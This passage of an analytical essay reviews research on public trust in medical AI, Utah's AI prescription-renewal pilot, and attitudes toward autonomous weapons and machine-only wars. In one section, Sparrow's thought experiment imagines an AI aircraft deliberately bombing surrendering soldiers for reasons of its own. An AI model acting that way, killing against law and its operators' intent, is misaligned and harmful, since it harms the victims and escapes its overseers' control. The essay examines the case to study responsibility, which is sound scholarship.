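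Uniqueness neglect resembles Crawford's objection, but the two differ in who has good grounds to raise them. A patient from a group missing from the training data has good reason to doubt the stated accuracy. Most patients don't, because they are not unusual. If a machine and a doctor have the same overall record and the machine does worse with unusual patients, it must do better with ordinary ones. Uniqueness neglect is also an objection about performance, because a patient who raises it expects the machine to do worse in their own case and so doesn't accept outcome parity.

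### The same advice under different labels

For *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, psychologists at the University of Würzburg tested whether people think less of medical advice when they believe it came from an AI. They showed 2,280 people identical advice and said that it came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told AI was involved, even alongside a doctor (Bartsch, 2024, *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice*).

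The result can reverse when the labels are removed. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a study by MIT researchers in which 300 people read medical advice without knowing who had written it. They found the AI's answers more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. Distrust of the AI label therefore does little to protect people from bad advice, because it lowers their opinion of good and bad answers alike, and without the label they judge an answer by how it reads.

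More recent work also finds that the content of the advice matters. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, describes a study in which people found health advice more credible from a human nurse than from an AI, but the nature of the advice often mattered more than its source. The American Marketing Association's *Patients trust AI more when the news is bad* summarises five earlier studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI than a human when told they needed no care. The gap was smaller when the symptoms were worrying. This caution is sensible, since a false all-clear can be fatal, while a false alarm usually just wastes an appointment.

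An AI doctor also affects patients in ways that a rating scale wouldn't measure. Mayer (2026) describes an experiment in which 163 healthy people consulted either a human doctor or a supposed AI that a person secretly controlled. Participants were less stressed with the supposed AI, according to their own ratings and the hormone cortisol in their saliva. But those who used the chatbot version remembered the least. People who found the consultation more credible felt more stress, so participants may have been calmer with the supposed AI partly because they didn't take it very seriously.

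Surveys that let people combine a doctor with an AI find more support. An American study from 2026 varied several features of a medical AI and found that accuracy mattered most. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that the presence of a clinician raised the likelihood of choosing a visit that used AI by 18.4%. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* adds that approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, and training data that represented patients well also helped. The University Network's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech* reports that in two national surveys, most Americans trusted doctors over AI with health decisions, but many welcomed a tool that helps doctors find early signs of cervical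 cancer.

These results seem to conflict with the Würzburg experiment, where the doctor who used AI did worse than the doctor alone. But they show that adding a doctor makes an AI more acceptable, which is compatible with doctors sometimes becoming less acceptable when they use AI. Longoni and colleagues' finding that resistance vanished once a physician had the final say is harder to reconcile with Würzburg. In their version the doctor clearly made the decision, whereas a label such as "human + AI" lets people imagine a doctor who signs whatever the machine produces.

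### When the machine is much better at diagnosis

Hinton's ten-point gap now looks small for diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

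A lead of 47 points, or even 33, is far beyond the switching point that Longoni and colleagues' figures suggest. The lead would probably shrink in a clinic, because real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, and a generalist would normally refer such a puzzling case to a specialist. The scores also count correct diagnoses but not the harm from wrong ones, so they don't show whether the AI's mistakes are more dangerous. But the scenario doesn't require a lead this large, and a third of it would be enough for Hinton.

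Diagnosis also suits AI better than surgery does, because an AI can give reasons for a diagnosis and a doctor can check them against the test results before anyone acts. The stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, but a doctor can still judge whether they are good ones. This lets the AI act as an adviser, which is the role most patients in the surveys wanted it to have.

The doctor's contribution is less clear. Suppose a doctor and the AI each diagnose the hard cases, and their errors are independent. The AI alone is right in 0.83 × 0.64, or 53%, of cases, and the doctor alone in 0.36 × 0.17, or 6%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the AI about nine times out of ten. If the same cases tend to be hard for both, the doctor's share is even smaller. A doctor who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would therefore make the results much worse, and one who never overruled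 it would add nothing. To improve the results, the doctor must be able to recognise the cases where the AI is wrong and they are right.

Doctors may find it difficult to catch an AI's mistakes. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence, including one in which the treatment had no effect. It also cites a study in which people using AI took 41% longer to identify errors than people without it. Patients who accept AI because a doctor is supervising it may be less protected than they think.

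### Prescription renewals in Utah

In most places, the law is still written for human prescribers. In January 2025 the Republican congressman David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027.

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced a programme that lets an AI renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI take part legally in such decisions. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs it under a "regulatory sandbox", which allows officials to waive state laws for promising technology. The AI can renew prescriptions for 192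 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how an AI system renews prescriptions. The system first checks the patient's identity and confirms that they are in Utah. A chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines, changes in health and whether the patient has been taking the drug. The system looks for warning signs and drug interactions and passes any problem to a human clinician. If it finds none, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy, for a fee of $4. Physicians have to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

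A check of 250 renewals would catch common errors but not rare ones. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That would be a lot for a service that might handle many thousands of renewals.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would approve 720 of every 1,000 requests, and a physician would object to about 65 of the approvals. Under full automation, those 65 would go straight to the pharmacy. Some of the objections may have been mistaken, and the 91% is hard to judge without knowing how often two physicians would disagree with each other. The sample was small and the physicians worked for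 Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

The state's own account is cautiously positive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months after the launch, says nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to abuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards in place made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have solid evidence of benefits.

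Many doctors were less happy. According to the head of the state's medical licensing board in Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), board members learned of the programme from the news. In March, 11 of them asked the state to halt it because renewed drugs can have side effects and interactions. None of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said the state had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

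Part of the dispute is about which human the AI should match. In May, Utah considered whether to require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of that access with the information that prescribers across the United States usually have when they renew a drug. A critic might compare the AI with a family doctor who has known the patient for years, while someone whose prescription has run out and can't get an appointment would compare it with going without the drug.

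As of July 2026, human doctors still reviewed every renewal, though Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) presented the programme as a way to relieve severe shortages of clinicians. It can't relieve them much while a doctor has to approve each request. But renewing a prescription also means judging that nothing has gone wrong since the last renewal, and people were least willing to accept that kind of reassurance from a machine.

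## Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Unlike an AI surgeon, which a patient can refuse, it kills people when it works as intended and without their consent. Limited versions already exist. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto the source. Once it has found a target, its operators can no longer stop it.

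People still decide in advance what Harpy looks for. The philosophical argument is mostly about a weapon with far more discretion, one that could decide to commit a crime.

### A war crime without a criminal

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI does this deliberately and for reasons of its own, perhaps to save the cost of guarding prisoners or to frighten other soldiers who are watching. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face the charge when an AI does it, and rules out three candidates.

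The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who sent the weapon into battle seems a better candidate for responsibility. Officers who fire artillery accept the risk that some shells will land off target, and they answer for any deaths that result. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons but not for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it.

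The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering must matter enough that we would owe the machine something if we punished it and it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so there would be little point in building it to spare soldiers.

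The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Sparrow finds a similar gap with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to be in control but are too young to be held responsible themselves.

He thinks a gap like this rules out the weapon because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Courts also can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. An army could declare the officer responsible, but it would risk punishing someone for an act outside their control.

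This is a principled objection, since it doesn't depend on how often the machine commits crimes. Suppose human pilots unlawfully bomb surrendering soldiers in five of every 1,000 strikes, and the autonomous weapon does so in one. By Sparrow's argument, the pilots are still preferable, although a surrendering soldier would presumably prefer the machine. Many human war crimes go unpunished, but Sparrow only requires that somebody could fairly be punished.

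### Can anyone fill the gap?

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. This removes much of the unfairness to the officer, who would have volunteered. Accepting responsibility in advance works well for duties such as paying compensation or resigning, but less well for punishment, because a general who offers to go to prison for any murder his troops commit doesn't become guilty of those murders.

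Another reply starts from the fact that human soldiers also make their own decisions, within limits that their leaders set. *Algorithmic Aversion?* summarises Marcus Schulzke's argument that leaders and programmers would be responsible for an autonomous weapon to the extent that they failed to do what was necessary to prevent harm. An officer who sent a barely tested weapon into a crowded town would have failed in this way, and that choice was fully under the officer's control.

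This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If a careful officer deploys a well-tested weapon and it still bombs surrendering soldiers, nobody has been negligent, whereas a human pilot who did the same would be to blame. But Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and he objects only to weapons for which this is typical. His objection therefore depends more than it first appears on how often the weapon would carry out a criminal attack that no reasonable test or precaution could have prevented. If that happened once in a million strikes, it would be hard to distinguish from the accidents he accepts.

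Some critics reject the premise that the machine makes a decision. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. If the weapon is only a complicated tool, then its "decision" to bomb the soldiers is a defect or a design choice, and the people who built, tested and used it share the responsibility. Bryson takes a similar view of AI in general. This view fits current systems better than it fits Sparrow's imagined aircraft, which has beliefs, goals and perhaps a desire for revenge.

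The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that there would be no one to punish. A trial of the machine might give relatives a public verdict. But Sparrow reasonably argues that, although destroying a robot might satisfy a desire for revenge, it is closer to scrapping a faulty car than to punishing a criminal unless the robot can suffer.

### What people say before they hear any details

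Polls on autonomous weapons usually find opposition. In December 2018, the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries and found that 61% opposed the weapons and 22% supported them (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the poll. When Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons in 2020, 66% agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they could malfunction.

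Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that such polls mix up opposition to autonomous weapons in particular with opposition to weapons in general. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), he also suspects that many people have no settled opinion on the subject, so their answers depend on what they have just heard.

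Horowitz's experiment that year tested this by giving Americans different information about the weapon. Support rose when he presented the weapon as more effective than the alternatives or as a way to protect American troops. He used a convenience sample, so his results do not reliably show how many Americans support the weapons. The differences in support between versions are more trustworthy, because only the information about the weapon changed.

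Horowitz did not include a scenario in which the weapon was worse than the alternatives. Charli Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that his scenarios favoured it. Horowitz replied that people already opposed the weapon without prompting, so he wanted to know whether favourable information about it could change their minds.

Supporters in Carpenter's own survey of 1,000 Americans also favored the weapons mainly as a way to protect soldiers. Good Authority reports that most of their arguments were about saving American lives and that few mentioned foreign civilians. However, Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that people with military ties opposed the weapons more than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most.

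### Two drones over a Nigerian village

*Algorithmic Aversion?* compared three possible reasons for opposing such weapons: the risk of accidents, the lack of anyone to hold responsible, and the wrong of letting a machine decide who dies. In June 2022, a sample of 999 Americans read about a United Nations operation against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose remote human pilot chooses the target or one that uses a computer program to choose it. Both keep the troops out of danger, so troop safety can't explain a preference for one over the other.

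When participants learned nothing about the risk to civilians, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers told other groups how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents, and reported the effects as odds ratios. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous drone from about 0.075 to 0.15, which corresponds to a share of about 13%. When the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier, the odds were ten times those in the equal-risk group, or about 1.5, which implies that roughly 60% chose the autonomous drone.

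As in Bigman and Gray's choice between a doctor and a computer, most people wanted a human until the machine had the better record. But a much larger difference in risk raised the share choosing the autonomous drone only to about two-thirds, and the increase could easily be due to chance. The remaining third may have objected on principle or doubted the figures. Participants also had to choose one of the drones, so anyone who thought the commander should not bomb a village at all could not say so.

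Unless told otherwise, most people expect an autonomous drone to be more dangerous than one flown by a human pilot. A separate group of 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong people at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so fear of accidents explains only part of the aversion to autonomous drones.

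Responsibility seems to matter much less. One group was told that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killings. This group was no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than the group told only that the risks were equal. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. People who explained their choices in their own words also rarely mentioned responsibility, although 53% of opponents had agreed it was a reason when Ipsos suggested it.

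Sparrow argues about what is fair, not about what worries people, so none of this refutes him. The experiment may also have failed to remove the worry, because participants were promised that officers would be accountable, and Sparrow objects that holding them accountable would be unjust.

The evidence on dignity is harder to interpret. A month later, the researchers asked the same participants how far they agreed that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", along with questions about the dignity of terrorists and about an automated execution machine. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the statement about who may kill nearly repeats the choice it is supposed to explain. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference between the two drones when asked directly about dignity, though 41% thought being killed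 by the computer was less ethical.

Participants may also have been unusually willing to approve a strike because the enemy was Boko Haram. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and ran the experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The type of enemy made no significant difference, and information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets had similar effects in all four countries. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three.

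### Strong feelings about outcomes

A strong moral objection to a weapon can still depend on the results of using it. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) therefore ask both whether a person's attitude is a moral conviction and whether it concerns what the weapon inherently is or what happens when armies use it. The answers combine into four kinds of reasoning.

Four imaginary people oppose weapons that choose their own targets, each for a different reason. Anna believes that no machine may ever decide to kill a person. Ben objects just as passionately, but only because he believes the weapons will kill more children. Carla finds them creepy but doesn't think they are immoral, and David expects them to waste money. Good evidence that the weapons spare civilians should persuade Ben but not Anna, although both would tell a pollster that the weapons cross a moral line.

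In two surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different kinds of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Ben objects to how the weapons perform and Anna objects on principle, but the strength of their feelings doesn't show which kind of objection each has. This helps explain how 66% could speak of a moral line when participants switched drones so quickly.

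### Six uses in nine countries

Armies use AI for much more than autonomous killing. The United States, for example, reportedly used it to select targets for its air strikes against Iran in 2026, while people made the final decisions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines whether people object to military AI in general or only to the autonomous killing that dominates the debate. Between January and March 2026, Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

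The six uses form a grid of lethality (whether the AI takes part in killing) and automation (how much of the decision it makes). Separating the two lets readers tell whether people dislike AI that kills, AI that acts alone, or only the combination. The table gives the average of the nine national means for each use.

| What the AI does | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images: 5.27 | Identifies possible targets for air strikes: 5.05 |
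| Recommends, with a human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes: 5.15 | Suggests ways to attack during combat: 4.92 |
| Acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications: 5.10 | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention: 4.51 |

Moving from a recommendation to full autonomy lowered the rating by only 0.06 points when nobody died, but by 0.42 points when the AI was killing people. Lethality alone lowered it by about 0.2 points when a person made the decision. If the two effects simply added up, autonomous killing would have scored about 4.9, but its actual rating was nearly 0.4 points lower. Autonomous killing was the lowest-rated use in every country.

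The first two rows of the grid differ little in automation, because identifying a target and suggesting an attack both leave the decision to a person. The uses also differ in other ways. Evacuation routes probably appeal to people because they save lives. The autonomous weapon is described as a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which sounds more acceptable than a drone hunting suspects in a village. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

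### Did most people accept it?

*Beyond Killer Robots* describes public opinion as "conditionally permissive". On its scale from 1 to 7, 53 of the 54 national averages are on the favourable side of the midpoint, 4, and the exception is autonomous killing in Britain. The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5 and reports that every use scored above it in every country. Elsewhere it says Britain is below the midpoint, which is true only if the midpoint is 4.

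| Country | Mean rating of autonomous killing | People who gave a rating, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.89 | 767 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 754 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 846 |
| US | 4.31 | 779 |
| France | 4.42 | 674 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 747 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 796 |
| China | 4.98 | 903 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 902 |

The margin of error is about 0.14 points in Britain and Germany, so British opinion is indistinguishable from neutral and German opinion is barely above it. Even a clearly favourable average doesn't mean most people approve. If 40% of people choose 7 and 60% choose 3, the average is 4.6, yet a majority finds the weapon inappropriate. Opinions in the survey varied enough for this to matter.

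Many people also gave no rating. In France, 28.5% said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. For half of all French respondents to approve of autonomous killing, 74% of those who rated it would have to approve. The people who rated none of the uses also tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to autonomous killing, so the averages probably overstate public acceptance. The survey is evidence that people object to autonomous killing more than to other military uses of AI, but it doesn't show that most people accept it.

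Respondents were much stricter when they judged a general principle. Their average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.13 out of 7 in Britain and 6.09 in Spain. Yet Spaniards gave autonomous killing an average of 4.87, so some of them must have endorsed the principle without objecting to the weapon. An average of 6.09 requires at least 70% to have agreed with the principle (5 or higher). If all of them had rated the weapon 3 or lower, its average couldn't have exceeded 4.2, or about 4.7 after allowing for people who skipped a question. Perhaps they thought that switching on a defence system counts as human control, or perhaps they agreed with the principle until they pictured enemy soldiers approaching.

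### Why optimism about AI predicts support

Jungherr and colleagues tested three explanations for people's average rating of the six uses. People might judge military AI by their opinion of AI in general, by whether they think machines should ever be allowed to decide to kill, or by how readily they accept military force. The researchers included all three in one regression, along with views on international politics, age, gender and education.

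Belief in AI's benefits predicted support best (b = 0.45). A person who scored one point higher on benefits rated the six uses 0.45 points higher on average than someone otherwise alike in the model. Across the whole benefits scale, the difference is 2.7 points. The coefficient for acceptance of military force was 0.17, or about one point across the whole scale. The coefficient for principled opposition to lethal autonomy was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

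The last result is less surprising than it sounds, because five of the six uses don't involve a machine that decides to kill. Someone can reject autonomous weapons completely and still want AI to find evacuation routes. When the researchers analysed autonomous killing separately, principled opposition did lower support, but its effect was about a quarter as strong as that of belief in benefits, measured on a common scale.

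Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people know little about military AI and therefore judge it by the AI they meet in everyday life. Belief in AI's benefits might also predict support because optimists expect AI to make fewer mistakes, and so are less likely to object to its performance. Respondents had to guess how well the AI performed because none of the six descriptions included this information, and in the drone experiment, expected mistakes strongly affected support. The benefits questions also overlap with the subject, since one is about whether AI will help governments manage crises.

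People who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive (b = 0.10). The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous may not want their own army to go without it. This explanation fits an older Brookings poll, in which 30% of adult internet users thought AI should be developed for warfare, but 45% did if adversaries were already doing so.

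A more mundane explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. Their answers would make support correlate with ratings of both benefits and risks. They would also hide some of the effect of principled opposition, because these respondents would agree that machines must never kill but also rate every military use as appropriate. The published results can't rule this out.

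Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support. Two Germans chosen at random will usually disagree more than the average German and the average American do.

### Keeping a person in charge

Sparrow doubts that having a human make the final decision solves the problem, though it removes many people's discomfort. He describes fighter pilots whose computers interpret the radar data and label each aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong and the pilot fires, the pilot formally made the decision but had little chance of making it correctly.

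Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested a simple version of this situation. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

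In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases after advice from a well-tested source and in 4.6% after advice from one still in testing.

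The cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public (45.1%). Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but participants may simply have trusted their own first answer, as people also do when the advice comes from a human.

The researchers think that military training may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice. But the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were much better at the task from the start. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The adjustment for practice scores makes this difference in skill a less likely explanation, but the study can't separate the effect of training from the other differences between West Point cadets and students in Sweden or Japan.

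People have been killed both when a crew overruled a correct machine and when the machine was wrong. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. Patriot missile defences have mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. A person in charge can prevent an error like the Patriot's only by noticing it and overruling the machine, but the freedom to overrule also allowed the *Vincennes* crew to make their mistake.

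Sparrow also expects armies to find human approval too slow. The participants had at least seven seconds for each aircraft, and air combat may leave less time than a person needs. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor. He argues that once one country has weapons that don't wait for permission, every other country will have a powerful incentive to build them too.

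## Wars fought only by machines

If every country builds weapons that can attack without human approval, soldiers may have little left to do on the battlefield. Thought experiments imagine several kinds of war without soldiers. In a one-sided war, one country sends machines against people. In a machine-only war, both countries send only machines. In a simulated war, a computer calculates who would have died. These scenarios are mainly about who is in danger, so it often makes little difference whether the machines choose their own targets or a remote pilot does.

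### Killing without risk

The philosopher Bradley Strawser thinks that an army fighting a just war has a duty to use drones where it can. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes his "principle of unnecessary risk", under which someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should not expose that person to "potentially lethal risk" unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that nothing safer would. By this principle, an officer shouldn't send a soldier to defuse a bomb by hand if a robot can do it, or send a crewed aircraft if a drone can hit the same target. Strawser sees drones as "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving warriors further from their enemies (*The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 1000-Word Philosophy, 2014).

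The principle applies only if the goal is good and the safer method doesn't violate justice or make the world worse. Someone who believes that drones cause more wars can therefore accept the principle and still reject drones. The principle also gives little support to autonomous weapons, because a drone pilot at a distant base is already safe. Strawser opposes drones that select targets on their own, and said in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* that a morally responsible human has to be involved.

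The law professor Paul Kahn argued in 2002 that riskless war undermines the soldier's licence to kill, as McMahan (2012) explains in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*. Kahn regards soldiers as morally innocent, even if their country is in the wrong, because they don't choose their wars. He therefore thinks only self-defence can justify killing them. Soldiers on opposing sides may kill each other because each side puts the other at risk. On this view, a drone pilot whom the enemy can't reach can't claim self-defence.

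McMahan replies that Kahn's account would also rule out many wars that seem clearly justified. Suppose a government is massacring an unarmed minority and a neighbouring country sends troops to stop it. The government's soldiers pose no danger to these troops until the troops attack, so on Kahn's account the troops may not fire first, and the killers can protect themselves by ignoring them. Kahn allows intervention where both local sides are already fighting, but this leaves out victims who cannot fight back. The danger to the victims is a better justification for intervening, and it applies to a drone pilot as well as an infantryman.

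In a later version of Kahn's argument, the scholar Neil Renic counts the risk from the whole opposing force, not just from the soldier under attack. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, this explains why an army may bomb barracks and supply convoys that threaten nobody at that moment. Renic's version fits ordinary wars better than Kahn's, but the massacre is still a counterexample if the government's army poses no threat to the rescuers.

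Another worry is that protecting soldiers can endanger civilians. NATO lost nobody in the Kosovo War of 1999, but its bombing killed about 500 civilians. The bombing would have been more precise if the pilots had taken more risk by flying lower. Drones can weaken this trade-off because they can fly low and slowly without endangering a crew. But Olsthoorn points out that they still kill more civilians than not attacking, which matters if armies use them where they would never have sent a pilot.

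The people under attack will also adapt. In 1993, Somali fighters killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu, and President Clinton decided to withdraw. Destroying 18 drones would hardly have had the same effect. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) therefore expects that a weaker side with no enemy soldiers to fight on the battlefield will either give up or attack its enemy's leaders, allies and civilians.

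### Why a beaten robot army need not surrender

Kahn's argument doesn't apply to a war in which machines destroy only other machines. But countries fight to get something, and a battle between robots may not settle who gets it.

Imagine North demands $100 billion from South as compensation for polluting a shared river. If they fight, South will pay the full amount if it loses and nothing if it wins. Each side would rather settle if the settlement is better than what it expects from war. Suppose a war with soldiers costs each side the equivalent of $30 billion, mostly in lives, while a war with robots costs each $5 billion.

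| What the two sides expect | Cost of war to each side | Least North will accept | Most South will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put North's chance of winning at 60% | $30 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |
| Both put North's chance of winning at 60% | $5 billion | $55 billion | $65 billion |
| Each puts its own chance of winning at 60% | $30 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion |
| Each puts its own chance of winning at 60% | $5 billion | $55 billion | $45 billion |

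Suppose North has a 60% chance of winning $100 billion in a war and would spend $5 billion on robots. The chance is worth $60 billion, so fighting is worth $55 billion after subtracting the cost of the robots. If the two sides agree about who is likely to win, they can still make a deal even when war is cheap. If both are too confident, the high cost of a war with soldiers still leaves room for a settlement, but with robots no payment is acceptable to both, so they fight.

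Suppose North's robots destroy all of South's. South can still refuse to pay, although the calculation assumed that the loser would pay. Its robots are gone either way, so their loss is no reason to give in. It could build and lose 19 more robot armies for $95 billion, which is still cheaper than paying. It could also refuse without building any more, which would cost it nothing if North is willing to attack only robots.

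To get the money, North has to threaten something South values, such as ports and power stations worth $150 billion. If South thinks there is an even chance that North will carry out the threat, its expected loss is $75 billion, so it might offer that much but not $100 billion. North may then threaten more valuable targets, including people. Even an attack on power stations would kill some people by cutting power to hospitals and water systems.

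North might not have to carry out the threat. Gartzke notes that the losing side should give in once it understands that its enemy is willing to inflict enough harm. A machine-only war can therefore end without bloodshed, but only because South fears what would come next. The battle showed that North could bomb South's cities, but it revealed much less about whether North was willing to, because North had risked only machines.

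The war could also stay bloodless if little is at stake. If North had asked for only $3 billion, South would have paid rather than spend $5 billion on another army. And North wouldn't need South's agreement if its robots could take what it wanted, such as an uninhabited island. But South could rebuild its army and try to take the island back, which is why Gartzke expects the winner to attack the loser's factories. If only robots work there, North might destroy the factories without killing anyone, but South could still refuse to pay.

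Real wars offer some support for this account. In 1991, bombing wrecked much of Iraq's military, but Saddam Hussein did not leave Kuwait until a ground invasion drove his army out. Serbia did withdraw from Kosovo after NATO's bombing, though NATO had lost nobody. The bombs killed people in both wars, so neither was close to bloodless. But Kosovo shows that a country can force another to give way without sacrificing its own soldiers. This fits the example, because what matters to South is the harm it expects to suffer.

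### A war inside a computer

"A Taste of Armageddon", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, imagines a war that kills people and leaves property alone, the reverse of a robot war. The planets Eminiar VII and Vendikar have been at war for 500 years, but they now fight by computer. A program simulates each attack and works out who would have died. Under a treaty, those people must report to disintegration chambers, where their own government kills them.

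Gartzke finds the treaty implausible because each planet would gain by secretly sparing its people. In the episode, a planet caught cheating would face real bombs, but this deters cheating only if each planet can check that the other's victims have really died. Both would also have a strong reason to hack the program, and they might well go to war over how it should work. If they agreed on every detail, they could predict roughly how the war would go and settle without killing anyone.

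In the simulated war, each planet learns how many deaths the other will bear, but nothing about whose real weapons are better. North and South, who fought with robots, learned whose robots were better but little about how much either side was willing to suffer.

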